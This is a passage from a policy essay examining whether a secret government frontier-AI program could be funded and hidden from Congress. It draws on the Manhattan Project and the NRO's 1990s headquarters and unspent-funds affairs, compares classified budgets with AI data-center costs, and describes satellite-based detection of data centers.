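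The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, about 0.2% of the US labor force. Many workers soon quit or lost their jobs, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by the end of the war.

Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of the electricity generated in the United States, according to *Correcting a Persistent Manhattan Project Statistical Error*, in which the physicist Cameron Reed checked wartime records. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who managed the project under Groves, wrote in his autobiography that the share was almost one-seventh, and a National Park Service sign at Oak Ridge still repeats that claim. Reed's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* puts national generation at the time at an average of about 23 billion kilowatt-hours a month, so Oak Ridge's share works out to a steady draw of roughly 280 megawatts. The gigawatt site that the Harrises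 propose for AI would use more than three times as much.

### The conditions that made it possible

Because the country was at war, most members of Congress in 1944 accepted their leaders' assurance that the work was secret and essential. Officials also relied on wartime loyalty among the workforce. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) notes that the project's own security history attributes the protection of information largely to patriotism and loyalty to the troops. The rivalry with China gives today's officials a similar argument, but without a war members have less reason to defer to it. A war with China could quickly restore that deference.

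Broad budget headings still exist. Edmondson, who reads spending bills for a living, says "expediting production" would not have caught her attention in 1944, and she still worries that she has missed something large behind a dull phrase. An ordinary member of Congress who reads a public defense bill has the same problem. Members of the relevant committees are better placed than Engel was, because intelligence agencies now send them classified budget books and notices of reprogramming. Patterson could refuse to answer a subcommittee's questions and still get his transfer. If an official tried that today, the committee would have statutes to cite against him.

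The wartime press censorship has no equivalent today. On June 28, 1943, the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium, plutonium and a list of related subjects. Compliance was voluntary, and the Army's security staff checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips. One of the serious slips came in late 1943, when several Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's draft service as saying that the Oak Ridge works was secretly making a weapon that might end the war. Officials had the story withdrawn before it spread far. In 2026, reporters have written at length about the NSA's dealings with AI companies while officials decline to describe them.

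An expert quoted in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* says that hiding such a project from Congress and the press "would be impossible today". This is probably true of the press, but Edmondson is less sure about Congress. People on Capitol Hill told her that any member who learned such a secret now would rush to the cameras, but she thinks members who have reached senior seats on national security committees tend to keep quiet. Members who talk often feel that a briefing told them too little, as Engel did.

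The censors also advised the Army to let newspapers near Hanford report the government's land purchases, because total silence would attract more attention. The stories did not threaten secrecy as long as they left out the site's purpose and its links to the project's other sites. This method would still work. A county newspaper today could report a new data center's land, jobs and tax breaks in full without learning which models will run there, so no censor would have to ask it to withhold anything.

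The technology was obscure. American scientists began withholding papers on uranium fission in 1940, and in 1944 a senior senator who worked on military spending had still never heard the word "fission". Legislators who wondered about Oak Ridge suspected waste. AI is famous, so a legislator who found an unexplained government data center would immediately suspect an AI program. Outsiders would find it much harder to guess what a particular unreleased model can do, especially when companies withhold their methods, as the physicists did.

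The last condition was that Congress had no intelligence committees until the 1970s and that no law required the president to tell anyone about a secret program. Roosevelt chose whom to inform and when, and he waited until he needed their votes. His choice looks much like a Gang of Eight briefing today, but the law now requires notice of many secret programs before they start, when Congress can still easily refuse the money. When the project's leaders asked legislators for help in 1944, the project had already spent more than $400 million. The seven legislators agreed to support it at their first briefings, with little chance to get independent advice on whether the bomb would work. Senator Rockefeller complained of the same handicap in 2003.

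## The National Reconnaissance Office headquarters and its unspent billions

When the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) began planning a headquarters in 1989, Congress had permanent intelligence committees, which it had lacked in 1944. Their members knew the office existed and approved its budget every year. Yet in 1994 the Senate committee complained that it had never learned the full price of the office's new buildings, four towers in a business park in suburban Virginia. A year later legislators found that the office had also built up billions of unspent dollars, and that its own leaders had not known the total.

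The government set up the NRO in 1961 to run its spy satellites, and first admitted that the office existed in September 1992. At a public hearing of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in August 1994, R. James Woolsey, who oversaw the intelligence agencies as Director of Central Intelligence, recalled saying the initials "NRO" to a cleared colleague in a Pentagon corridor in 1968 and worrying that he had broken the security rules (*NRO Headquarters Project*, 1995).

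Until the end of 1992 the office was really three organizations. The Air Force ran its satellite programs from Los Angeles, while the CIA and the Navy ran theirs from the Washington area. They competed and duplicated work. The Senate intelligence committee, which later objected to the building, had asked for the three to be brought under one roof. Martin Faga, the office's director from 1989 to 1993, later said that Congress had pressed him to do it.

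### A building in Rockwell's name

The office could not buy land under its own name, because its staff could not say that name in public. The project manager, Roger Marsh, instead used a subsidiary of the defense contractor Rockwell International as the office's "face to the world", according to *Westfields* (Moreno, 2015), an account from the office's own history center. The subsidiary dealt with landlords and real estate agents, while Marsh's staff directed it without identifying themselves as government employees. In November 1990 the subsidiary bought 68 acres in the Westfields development in Chantilly, near Dulles airport, for about $24 million.

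The neighbors thought this was a Rockwell project. A local developer planted at least 1,500 trees around the edge, which screened the office for security and won it an environmental award from Fairfax County. The subsidiary also bought four or five acres that the office didn't plan to use, partly to keep a motel from being built next door. The cover cost money, because Rockwell paid property taxes that the government would not have owed if it had owned the building openly.

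Keeping the building secret also removed people who would have checked the plans. Federal offices are normally built through the General Services Administration, which manages civilian government buildings, or through the Pentagon's military construction process. Jimmie Hill, the office's deputy director, testified that neither could deliver a building that the government did not acknowledge. The NRO therefore used the special contracting powers of the Director of Central Intelligence, and Congress had agreed in 1990 that the NRO could contract for its buildings directly.

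In a floor debate two days after the hearing, Senator Dennis DeConcini, the committee's chairman, argued that this left only the congressional committees to watch the spending (U.S. Senate, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995*, 1994). A joint Defense Department and CIA review later partly supported his view, finding that the secrecy had not raised construction costs much, but that an openly built headquarters might have had an independent check on its size and ended up smaller.

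The project began as two towers for headquarters staff and a few program managers. Faga approved a third tower in 1991 and a fourth in 1992, after an outside panel recommended moving everyone in. The four towers had about one million square feet of space, a fifth as much as the Pentagon, for roughly 2,900 people, a third of them contractors' employees. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and Congress was cutting defense spending.

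### A cost with no line of its own

Intelligence agencies divided their requests to Congress into new initiatives, ongoing initiatives and the *base*, the cost of continuing what they already did. The CIA gave its 1980s headquarters extension a separate entry in its budget book, with a picture and a budget, but the NRO put its headquarters in the base. Hill said this was because the base represented the country's existing intelligence capability, and an office building added nothing to it.

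Within the base, the cost was included under "Miscellaneous Support". In the book for fiscal 1995, this heading also covered supplies, travel, training, vehicles and entertaining guests. The accompanying text gave the size and location of the complex but not its price. In January 1992, in the book for fiscal 1993, the office told Congress that it planned three buildings with 800,000 square feet. A year later it described four buildings with about a million square feet, on 70 acres in western Fairfax County.

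In the classified annex for fiscal 1991, the congressional committees had written that the office's land and building purchases needed their prior approval. In the annex for fiscal 1994, they complained that the base budget lacked detail and demanded a full account of each program's entire request. The intelligence agencies wrote in their February 1994 budget summary, "We are complying with this directive." But the NRO's own budget volume that month still listed the headquarters under Miscellaneous Support. Hill testified that his office had taken the word "program" to mean its satellites.

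Senator Howard Metzenbaum said that even the NRO had no running total and struggled to compile one when the committee's auditors asked. The committee had meanwhile received several figures that measured different things.

| When the committee got it | Figure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1992 | $455 million | Two written answers added together, one for three towers and one for the fourth, including some running costs |
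| November 1992 | $186 million | The staff's own sum, from a quoted $175 per square foot that left out communications equipment, furniture and taxes |
| Mid-1994 | $347 million | The project's budget, with a reserve for overruns |
| Mid-1994 | $302 million | The project manager's estimate of the final cost |
| August 1994 | $310 million | The figure that officials gave when they made the project public |

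DeConcini told the Senate that his committee had never known, "at any time, in any form", that the price would approach $347 million. He overstated this, because the two 1992 answers were replies to the committee's own questions, and adding them would have given a higher number. But the answers were on separate pages, and a few months later the office briefed the staff with a price per square foot that implied less than half as much. The staff believed the lower figure, which was also more recent.

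### Why the committee asked in 1994

The discovery came from outside the budget process. In 1993 DeConcini and the committee's vice chairman, John Warner, asked their staff to survey every building the intelligence agencies used. The auditors started in November, and in late April 1994 they narrowed their review to the NRO headquarters.

According to a 1998 magazine article that Moreno cites, Art Grant, the committee aide who handled the NRO's budget, noticed the site on his way to the airport in January 1994. He already knew that it had four buildings, but their size astonished him. At the hearing, Marsh complained that he had tried about eight times in two years to get Grant to visit, and that Grant had always been too busy. DeConcini replied that Grant drove past the site twice a day.

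Grant's workload explains much of what went wrong. Hill estimated that 25 to 30 people worked on the NRO's budget, and Grant also had other duties. Hill acknowledged the disparity when Warner asked him about it.

The auditors briefed Warner on July 26, and he and DeConcini wrote to the executive branch within days. According to DeConcini, Woolsey wanted to keep the headquarters project secret for another 18 months, although the government had admitted the NRO's existence almost two years earlier. President Clinton declassified the project on August 8.

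### Two accounts of what Congress knew

At the August 10 hearing, several senators accused the office of concealment. Richard Bryan said officials seemed to have practiced "the covert art" on the committee. DeConcini's staff had searched the transcript of every hearing at which Faga appeared and found no mention of the complex. Hill had mentioned it in two lines in 1993.

Warner was more careful. He said reports that Congress knew nothing were "simply not true", because the committee knew the office was building in northern Virginia. His complaint was about scope and cost. He read aloud from the budget book and asked how anyone could tell that the passage referred to a building. Marsh directed him to a later paragraph, which gave the square footage. Warner then asked where the cost was, and Marsh conceded that he and his superiors had "clearly been negligent" in not listing it separately.

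Officials replied that they had informed Congress from the start. In September 1990 Faga had written to the committee's chairman at the time, David Boren, about a plan for up to 1.3 million square feet in three phases. Investigators later counted 22 letters about the project from Faga to the committees. Faga, who had once worked for the House intelligence committee, said he wrote them because legislators who could not judge the billions spent on satellites "all think they understand real estate".

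Letters about the project did not ensure that legislators remembered it. Hill recalled Faga briefing Boren, who left partway through. Boren told DeConcini that he recalled no briefing and that the signature on a request to move $22 million into the project was not his. DeConcini said he was not accusing anyone of impropriety.

The House intelligence committee sided with the NRO. At its own hearing on August 11, the chairman, Dan Glickman, said the office had not tried to hide the project from Congress. Larry Combest, a Republican member, blamed the senators' inattention to their committee work. The House committee had received much the same budget books. Its chairman in 1992, David McCurdy, had also received a letter about the fourth tower, and Congress had approved the $22 million that December.

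In November 1994 the joint review found no intent to mislead Congress. This finding deserves some caution because the departments that supervised the NRO were reviewing their own conduct, but the letters and budget books support it. The reviewers also thought the cost per square foot was reasonable. They faulted the office for breaking budget guidelines, which required it to treat the headquarters as a new initiative, and found that the building had room for another 500 to 1,000 people.

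The senators were therefore right about the price but wrong if they meant that the office had hidden the building. A budget line for "new headquarters, $347 million" would have forced the committees to decide whether they wanted a building that size. Metzenbaum was sure they would have approved a smaller one. Instead, the committees approved a large sum for general support each year, and the office built the towers a piece at a time.

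Woolsey, who oversaw the agency, testified that he knew of the project but that he too had learned its cost only "very recently". He said he left the layout of each budget to the agency concerned. He first visited the site after the senators began asking questions.

### How the satellite money piled up

Laurie (2001), in *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office*, another of the office's own histories, explains the larger dispute that followed. Satellites take years to build, but Congress funded them in yearly installments. The NRO's program managers kept a reserve so that a late launch or a budget cut would not stop work. From one year to the next, they carried over money that Congress had appropriated and the office had committed to a purpose but not yet spent, a practice officials called *forward funding*.

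Suppose Congress provides $500 million a year for a satellite, but a technical problem delays the work and the program spends only $400 million. The manager keeps the other $100 million. If the next request again assumes that everything will run on time, Congress provides another $500 million, and the reserve can grow to $200 million. Canceled programs and cost estimates that turn out too high also add to the reserve.

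No law forbade the NRO from carrying over unspent money, and the Senate committee accepted that some carryover was prudent for advanced satellites. The NRO argued that carryover saved money by keeping programs steady. The committee objected to the amount, saying that money in the office's accounts could not go to other agencies or reduce the national debt.

Nobody could see the scale of the unspent money because each program had its own management and accounting system. The programs did not routinely report their balances to the comptroller at headquarters, let alone to Congress. When the agency was fully secret, the programs had hidden their work even from one another, and The New York Times compared them to "safes located in safes". The reorganization of 1992 merged the programs but left their books separate, so the director had no combined accounts for the agency.

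In July 1995, a first survey found that the National Reconnaissance Office had carried forward $1.7 billion in unspent money, and a fuller search of the records raised the total to $3.7 billion. In January 1996, The New York Times reported that the office had lost track of more than $2 billion, which is about the difference between the two figures. Magazine editors later rounded the total up to $4 billion.

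Some legislators had known that the NRO carried over unspent money from year to year, and Congress had already taken $1.2 billion from the office to allow for it. But no committee knew the total. Members of the House intelligence committee, who were inclined to defend the office's fast and informal management, were surprised too.

Senator Arlen Specter, who now chaired the Senate committee, suspected that officials had misled Congress and perhaps the Director of Central Intelligence. Senator Bob Kerrey, his vice chairman, said that the office had neither lost nor misspent any of the money, and Laurie found no slush fund. Separate books seem enough to explain the affair. But a manager could have used the same system to hide a reserve deliberately, and headquarters could not have told whether that had happened.

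### What Congress changed

The Senate acted on the headquarters first. The U.S. Senate's *DeConcini (and Others) Amendment No. 2557* (1994), proposed by DeConcini and Warner, withheld $50 million from the Miscellaneous Support account until the executive branch had reviewed the project and reported to the intelligence committees. It capped the project's total cost at $310 million and made the office follow the Defense Department's normal rules for buying land and buildings, unless the president decided that national security required an exception and reported it within 30 days.

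Congress responded with a rule for all the intelligence agencies. Any construction project costing more than $750,000, about 1/400 of the headquarters' cost, now had to appear as a separate item in the president's budget before Congress would authorize it.

The forward funding affair did more damage to the NRO. Congress took another $820 million from it to help pay for peacekeeping in Bosnia, and cut its budget requests for fiscal 1996 and 1997. The inspectors general of the CIA and the Defense Department examined the office. Keith Hall replaced Jeffrey Harris as director, and David Kier became deputy director, the post Hill had held. The new managers set up one contracting center and one financial system for the whole office, so headquarters could at last see every program's balance.

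The enthusiasm for openness faded within a few years. In 2000 a commission co-chaired by Kerrey recommended a new satellite office under much tighter secrecy and free of many procurement rules. "We've got to get back to black," said Kerrey, who had helped make the headquarters public in 1994.

### Which AI programs the reforms would reach

The construction rule would matter most for a government-built AI site. An intelligence agency building its own data center could not lawfully budget for it under general support, as the NRO did with its headquarters, because the project would need its own budget item. The committees would then know that a building was planned and what it would cost, although a vague title might still hide what the computers were for.

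The rule would not cover rented classified computing, because renting involves no construction for the government. The agency's payments to a cloud company could rise each year within its base budget, as the spending on the towers did. An aide could estimate the cost of the towers by multiplying their square footage by a price, but computing leased from a company that also serves thousands of other customers has no comparable visible measure.

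Unspent money could hide a program more completely, because the agency would not need to ask for an increase. The NRO's $3.7 billion was about twelve times the cost of its headquarters. Laurie does not link the reserve to the building, and spending it on an unrelated project would have required notice to the committees. The agency could avoid giving notice if its lawyers could fit the work under an activity Congress had already approved. If a satellite program held a contract for processing images, for example, its manager could use leftover money to order more computing under that contract and train a large model on the pictures. The committees would receive neither a new request nor a notice that money had moved.

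A single financial system makes it harder for an agency to hide unspent money, because the comptroller can see a large balance and ask about it. But legislators would learn of the balance only if the agency reported it or their own auditors looked for it, as two auditors did at Westfields.

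## Frontier AI spending compared with classified budgets

Anyone can estimate the cost of an AI data center from the electricity its servers use, much as they could estimate the cost of the National Reconnaissance Office's towers from their floor space. They can then compare that cost with the government's classified budgets to see roughly what those budgets could cover.

### The intelligence requests

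The government publishes the totals of its intelligence budget and almost nothing else about it. For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, it asked Congress for $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, according to *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It also requested $50.0 billion for the Military Intelligence Program, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. ("Department of War" has been the Defense Department's second name since September 2025.) The two requests total $131.9 billion.

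The first figure looks odd because the national request for fiscal 2026 was also $81.9 billion. In ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a table of yearly totals, no other national request since 2012 matches the previous year's. The administration may have frozen the request, the match may be chance, or someone may have copied the 2026 number by mistake. An error of a few billion dollars would barely change the comparisons that follow.

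Only the military request grew. It is 49% above the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request of $33.6 billion, a figure from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It is 62% above the $30.9 billion that Congress provided for that year, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The $16.4 billion increase over last year's request is about the size of the whole program in fiscal 2015. The department's only public explanation for the increase is a reference to the secretary's "strategic priorities".

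Congress often appropriates a different amount than requested. Fiscal 2025 is the latest year for which ODNI's table has both appropriated totals, $73.3 billion for the national program and $27.8 billion for the military one. Together they received $101.1 billion, $5.2 billion less than the year before. The largest one-year increase in the table was $9.8 billion, in fiscal 2023. In an ordinary year, then, a new $10 billion program would probably be noticeable in the published totals unless the agencies cut other spending to make room for it. If Congress grants the 2027 military request in full, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the increase includes such a program.

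### Classified money elsewhere in the Pentagon

The armed services have classified weapons, aircraft and satellites of their own. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the public list of the Pentagon's research and development requests, shows a "Classified Programs" summary line rising from $37.2 billion in fiscal 2026 to $58.7 billion in 2027. The Army accounts for only about $0.5 billion of that. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* reports $74.3 billion of classified money in the Air Force and Space Force requests, up from $54.6 billion. The Space Force's part nearly triples, to $17.3 billion.

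These sums can't simply be added to the intelligence budget, because the two overlap. For more than six decades, the Air Force's budget has included money that goes straight to other agencies, much of it for secret intelligence programs. This "pass-through" comes to $52.3 billion in the 2027 request. The published figures don't show how much of the two services' classified total of $74.3 billion is also counted in the intelligence budget. If all of it is, the secret budget is about $132 billion. If none of it is, the total is about $206 billion, before adding the classified programs of the Army, the Navy and the Pentagon's own agencies. The overlap is probably large, which favors the lower figure. The lower figure is also the more cautious one to compare with AI spending, because it makes any AI program look bigger.

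### The $350 billion with fewer labels

Another part of the Pentagon's 2027 request is public but unusually hard to follow. Congress normally gives the Pentagon *discretionary* money, which the appropriations committees divide among thousands of budget lines every year. For 2027 the administration asked for $1.1 trillion in discretionary money and another $350 billion in *mandatory* money, which Congress would provide through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. The armed services committees, not the appropriators, handle the defense part of such a bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2025 reconciliation law funded broad purposes and particular weapons, but came without the usual committee report linking each provision to a budget line. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the mandatory money would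 give the department "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds".

The 2027 request does contain line items, but some of the sums are very large. Of the $124.9 billion in mandatory research money, $100.5 billion is in a single Pentagon-wide account. The Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026) lists $155.5 billion in mandatory purchases, including $30.0 billion under the Defense Production Act, a law for expanding the defense industry. The regular request for Defense Production Act purchases is less than $0.5 billion. The office of the secretary of defense requests $30.5 billion in mandatory procurement and $0.2 billion in regular procurement, according to another Department of War (2026) budget volume.

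Even the government has had trouble keeping track of defense spending. Footnotes in the procurement list correct a $5.758 billion error in the Defense Department's budget appendix, which understated Army missile procurement and overstated Pentagon-wide procurement by that amount. The Congressional Research Service could not find all the budget lines that make up the $13.5 billion the Pentagon announced for defenses against hypersonic missiles.

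Most of this is not evidence of a hidden program. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) publicly lists $53.6 billion for "drone dominance", nearly all of it mandatory money. The Congressional Research Service also names AI as one of the priorities for the mandatory request, so a classified AI project could draw on money that Congress had knowingly given for AI in general. The Pentagon planned to spend $5.5 billion of mandatory money from the 2025 law on classified research in fiscal 2026, but for 2027 it put none under the "Classified Programs" heading.

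The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarizes a bill that moves nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into regular funding. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee justifies the move by saying that the armed forces need steady money and can't rely on "one-time infusions of cash alone". The committee doesn't cite oversight as a reason, but the move would put the money back under line-by-line yearly review.

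### What companies spend

The research organization Epoch AI estimates the size and cost of AI data centers from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost of a typical data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, the building, its power and cooling equipment, and construction labor. Some quoted prices are closer to $30 billion per gigawatt because they divide the cost by the power of the whole facility, including cooling.

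By November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 96 AI data centers, most of them in the United States, with a combined server power of 15.1 GW. At $44 billion per gigawatt, building them all would cost about $660 billion, five times the 2027 request for the two intelligence programs. That total covers several years of spending, but one Microsoft campus, Fairwater, will cost more than $100 billion when complete, which is more than the annual request for the entire National Intelligence Program.

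*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), also published by Epoch AI, estimates that the AI hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion in mid-2025. Based on the growth in Nvidia's sales, it projects that American buyers will spend an average of $230 billion a year on new hardware over the following three years.

The government's open spending on AI is small by comparison. GovWin's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* (2026), an analysis for government contractors, lists $1.2 billion for AI across the Energy Department, including seven supercomputers at two national laboratories. At the price Epoch AI gives, that would buy about 27 megawatts of server capacity, less than 3% of the capacity of the largest private site.

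### A worked example

Suppose an agency wants one gigawatt of servers. Buying it outright costs $44 billion, a third of both intelligence requests combined.

Using it for a year costs much less, because the equipment lasts more than a year. If the chips lose their value over four years, the life Berg and Ho use, and everything else over 15, the chips cost $7.5 billion a year and the rest $0.9 billion. A gigawatt running all year consumes 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which at an assumed $60 each adds about $0.5 billion. The total is about $9 billion, or 7% of the two requests. If the chips lasted only three years, the total would be about $11.5 billion.

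An agency could do a serious training run with a tenth of that capacity for 100 days, which would use up about $250 million of equipment and power. That is less than the cost of the 1994 headquarters, which was more than $300 million when prices were less than half what they are now.

These sums leave out staff, security and the supplier's profit, and they assume that somebody else uses the machines for the rest of their working lives. An agency renting from a cloud company would pay more. At the newest large sites, one gigawatt of server power provides as much computing power as about 1.2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the industry's standard unit (an *H100-equivalent*). The assumptions above work out to about $0.85 an hour per H100-equivalent. Rental prices vary with the chip, the length of the contract and demand, so $2 and $4 an hour serve here as trial figures.

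| What the agency gets | Cost without a supplier's profit | Rent at $2 to $4 an hour | Share of both intelligence requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW, bought outright | $44 billion | | 33% |
| 1 GW for a year | $9 billion | $21 to $42 billion | 7% at cost, 16 to 32% rented |
| 100 megawatts for 100 days | $0.25 billion | $0.6 to $1.2 billion | 0.2% at cost, 0.4 to 0.9% rented |

At $4 per chip-hour, renting a gigawatt of computing capacity for a year costs almost as much as buying it, so it would make little sense for an agency to rent that much for long. The short training run costs less than 1% of the classified budget at either price.

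The percentages make concealment look a little easier than it is, since no single agency controls $131.9 billion. A director would have to find the money in one agency's budget, where $9 billion would displace a great deal but a few hundred million would displace much less. The $3.7 billion that the National Reconnaissance Office had carried forward by 1995 would pay for about 15 of the short runs at cost.

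### A national project

Berg and Ho also worked out the largest plausible program. They imagined the government pooling the private sector's AI computing and raising investment to the share of the economy that earlier national projects took at their peaks. The Manhattan Project's peak share, 0.4%, would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA's share at the height of the Apollo program, 0.8%, would be $244 billion. (Chessen and Martell's lower figure for Apollo is a yearly share, while Berg and Ho count all of NASA in its peak year.)

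They estimated the resulting computing power in two ways. First, they took $244 billion a year for three years, set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware, and assumed that each dollar would buy 30% more computing every year. That would support a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations. Second, they projected Nvidia's sales to American buyers and assumed that one project controlled nearly all the chips. That gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10^29 operations. Their main estimate, 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, is around 500 times the computing used to train xAI's Grok 3, which they considered the largest model at the time.

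By one estimate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW of power, more than New York City uses on average. According to the same analysis, the United States could probably supply it, because utilities already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired generation in 2027.

Newer data make the project look harder. Chipmakers had delivered about 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide by late 2025, so the project would need nearly twice the world's stock at that time. The 7.4 GW figure also rests on two favorable assumptions: that the chips would run at 40% utilization, and that hardware would become 40% more energy-efficient every year. A site's power supply has to cover full load. The project's 27 million H100-equivalents would need 22 or 23 GW of servers at the ratio of chips to power in the largest sites of November 2026. That is about 50% more than all 96 tracked sites combined, and more than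 the planned gas plants could supply. Better chips in 2027 would lower the figure, though probably not to 7.4 GW.

The cost also rises, to about $1 trillion for 22.5 GW at $44 billion per gigawatt, or about $330 billion a year over three years. Construction has run behind forecast. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents during 2026, but a year later it had 1.1 million.

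Nobody could hide a project like this in an intelligence budget. Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized project, at $244 billion, is nearly twice the two intelligence programs' combined requests, and their Manhattan-sized one, at $122 billion, would use up 92% of them. They assumed ample money and political support, and did not assume secrecy. But they found that pooling existing computing, with no new purchases, would give the project four to five times as much as the largest single company has. Most of the cost would then already be on companies' books, so the government would mainly have to conceal an arrangement with several of the biggest companies in the world.

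### Which programs fit

The secret budget could, in principle, cover a government-built one-gigawatt site. Epoch AI found that tracked sites take 1 to 3.6 years to reach that size. Spread over three years, its $44 billion cost would be about $15 billion a year, slightly less than this year's increase in the military intelligence request and well below the $21.5 billion increase in classified research. The published totals don't rule out a secret data center, but neither increase is evidence of one, and growth in the Space Force's classified budget suggests that satellites account for part of the added spending.

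The defense and intelligence committees could find a frontier AI program if they read the classified budget books closely. Intelligence agencies must list construction separately, but that rule would cover only the $14 billion for the site and the building. An agency could list the servers under computing instead. Even then, the program would stay hidden only if the committees' staff overlooked $10 billion a year in new computers. A 100-megawatt site would be easier to miss because it would cost $4.4 billion in total. It would have about as much computing power as the leading AI data centers had in mid-2024.

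An agency could easily fit rented classified computing into a classified budget if it rented tens of megawatts, or a hundred megawatts for a few months. Renting a gigawatt all year would cost at least as much as owning a large new site, so committees would notice those payments too.

Secret access to a company's model needs almost no public money, so budget comparisons don't help legislators find this type of program.

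### Can a small budget reach the frontier?

People who follow AI might object that the cheap programs don't matter, because if the largest companies spend tens of billions of dollars on a single site, an agency with a few hundred million will get a far weaker system.

Berg and Ho calculate that 100 megawatts of current servers running for 100 days could do roughly 9 × 10^26 operations. That is about twice the computing used for Grok 3 in early 2025 and around 40 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. An agency could train a model of that size on intercepted communications or weapons data that no company has.

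The objection is right about catching up with the leading companies, though. A lab that devoted all of Colossus 2 to a 100-day run could do about nine times as much computation. Berg and Ho also warn that scaling up requires time-consuming experiments and trial runs in addition to the final run. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which took longer and needed far more human effort than expected. If those trials multiplied the agency's bill by five, it would still be about $1.2 billion at cost, but the agency would also need researchers whom the companies employ.

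Frontier training runs are also growing. Epoch AI projected in late 2025 that the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Using that many for 100 days would cost about $5 billion in equipment depreciation and power, or 4% of the two intelligence requests. But buying the machines would cost about $90 billion, and no site that Epoch AI was tracking in November 2026 had even half the computing capacity needed. To surpass the companies, an agency starting from scratch would therefore need either a budget too large to hide or the companies' own data centers.

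A classified program has less reason to build a model from scratch than the comparison implies, because an agency with a copy of a finished frontier model can train it further on secret data or run it for longer on a hard problem. According to Constantin, the labs told the NSA in 2026 that they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power. Ten days of extra training on 100 megawatts would cost about $115 million even at $4 an hour, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the two budget requests. The agency could pay for that out of an ordinary cloud contract, but it would still need a company to hand over the model.

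## Power, buildings and cooling that outsiders can see

A classified budget may be able to fund a gigawatt data center, but a contractor would still have to build it on open ground, and anyone can buy satellite images of the site. Researchers already use such images to find AI data centers and estimate how many chips they hold, without help from the owners.

### From a news story to a chip count

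Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that usually starts with a tip, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. After its staff read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and saw a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon site in Indiana that they had already studied. While looking for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft one.

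From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse. Analysts tell them apart by the cooling units with fans on top, the rows of backup generators, and the substation where the power lines come in.

Next they look for permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so the owner normally needs an air quality permit that lists each generator and its capacity. Many owners install enough generators to power the whole site, so the permit gives a first estimate of the site's power, though this is less and less true of the largest AI sites. Permit applications for gas turbines often include blueprints, the address and the owner's name.

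Cooling equipment gives a separate estimate of a site's power use. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site must be able to remove heat about as fast as it draws power. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain says his team concentrates on cooling for this reason. From the power, they can work out the computing capacity and the cost.

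In images where each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, analysts can count the cooling units and the fans on each one. Epoch AI gathered specifications for hundreds of cooling products and built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, fans and floor space. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and the model predicts a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The towers' water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, converts to about 212 MW.

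Three formulas then lead from cooling to chips:

- server power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting
- power of the whole site = server power × 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or × 1.4 for most others
- number of chips = server power ÷ (power of one chip × an allowance for the rest of the server and the network)

A site with 120 MW of server power could run about 98,500 Nvidia H100 chips, which draw 700 watts each. This estimate allows 1.74 watts of server power per watt of chip power, a ratio Epoch AI often uses. The whole site would draw 144 to 168 MW. If nobody knows which chips a site uses, Epoch AI assumes they are the kind the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

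In principle, the real cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, because it depends on how hard the equipment runs. Where Epoch AI had another figure to check against, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of it. This somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the staff had adjusted the model to fit the same figures. They also once mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site for a different type and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Comparing several independent sources helps to catch such errors. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

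On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the AI computing in use worldwide (90% interval 30% to 79%), up from about 15% a year earlier. Few of the missing sites are likely to be secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on large American sites that opened in 2024 or later and says it misses many sites below 100 MW. It has also lowered its cost estimate from $44 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt of server power, which would make a government-built site about a seventh cheaper than the older figure implies.

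The shortest construction time Epoch AI recorded for a gigawatt site was one year, which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, projected for Colossus 2. Even at that speed, a government-built site would be visibly under construction for a whole budget year.

### What pictures miss

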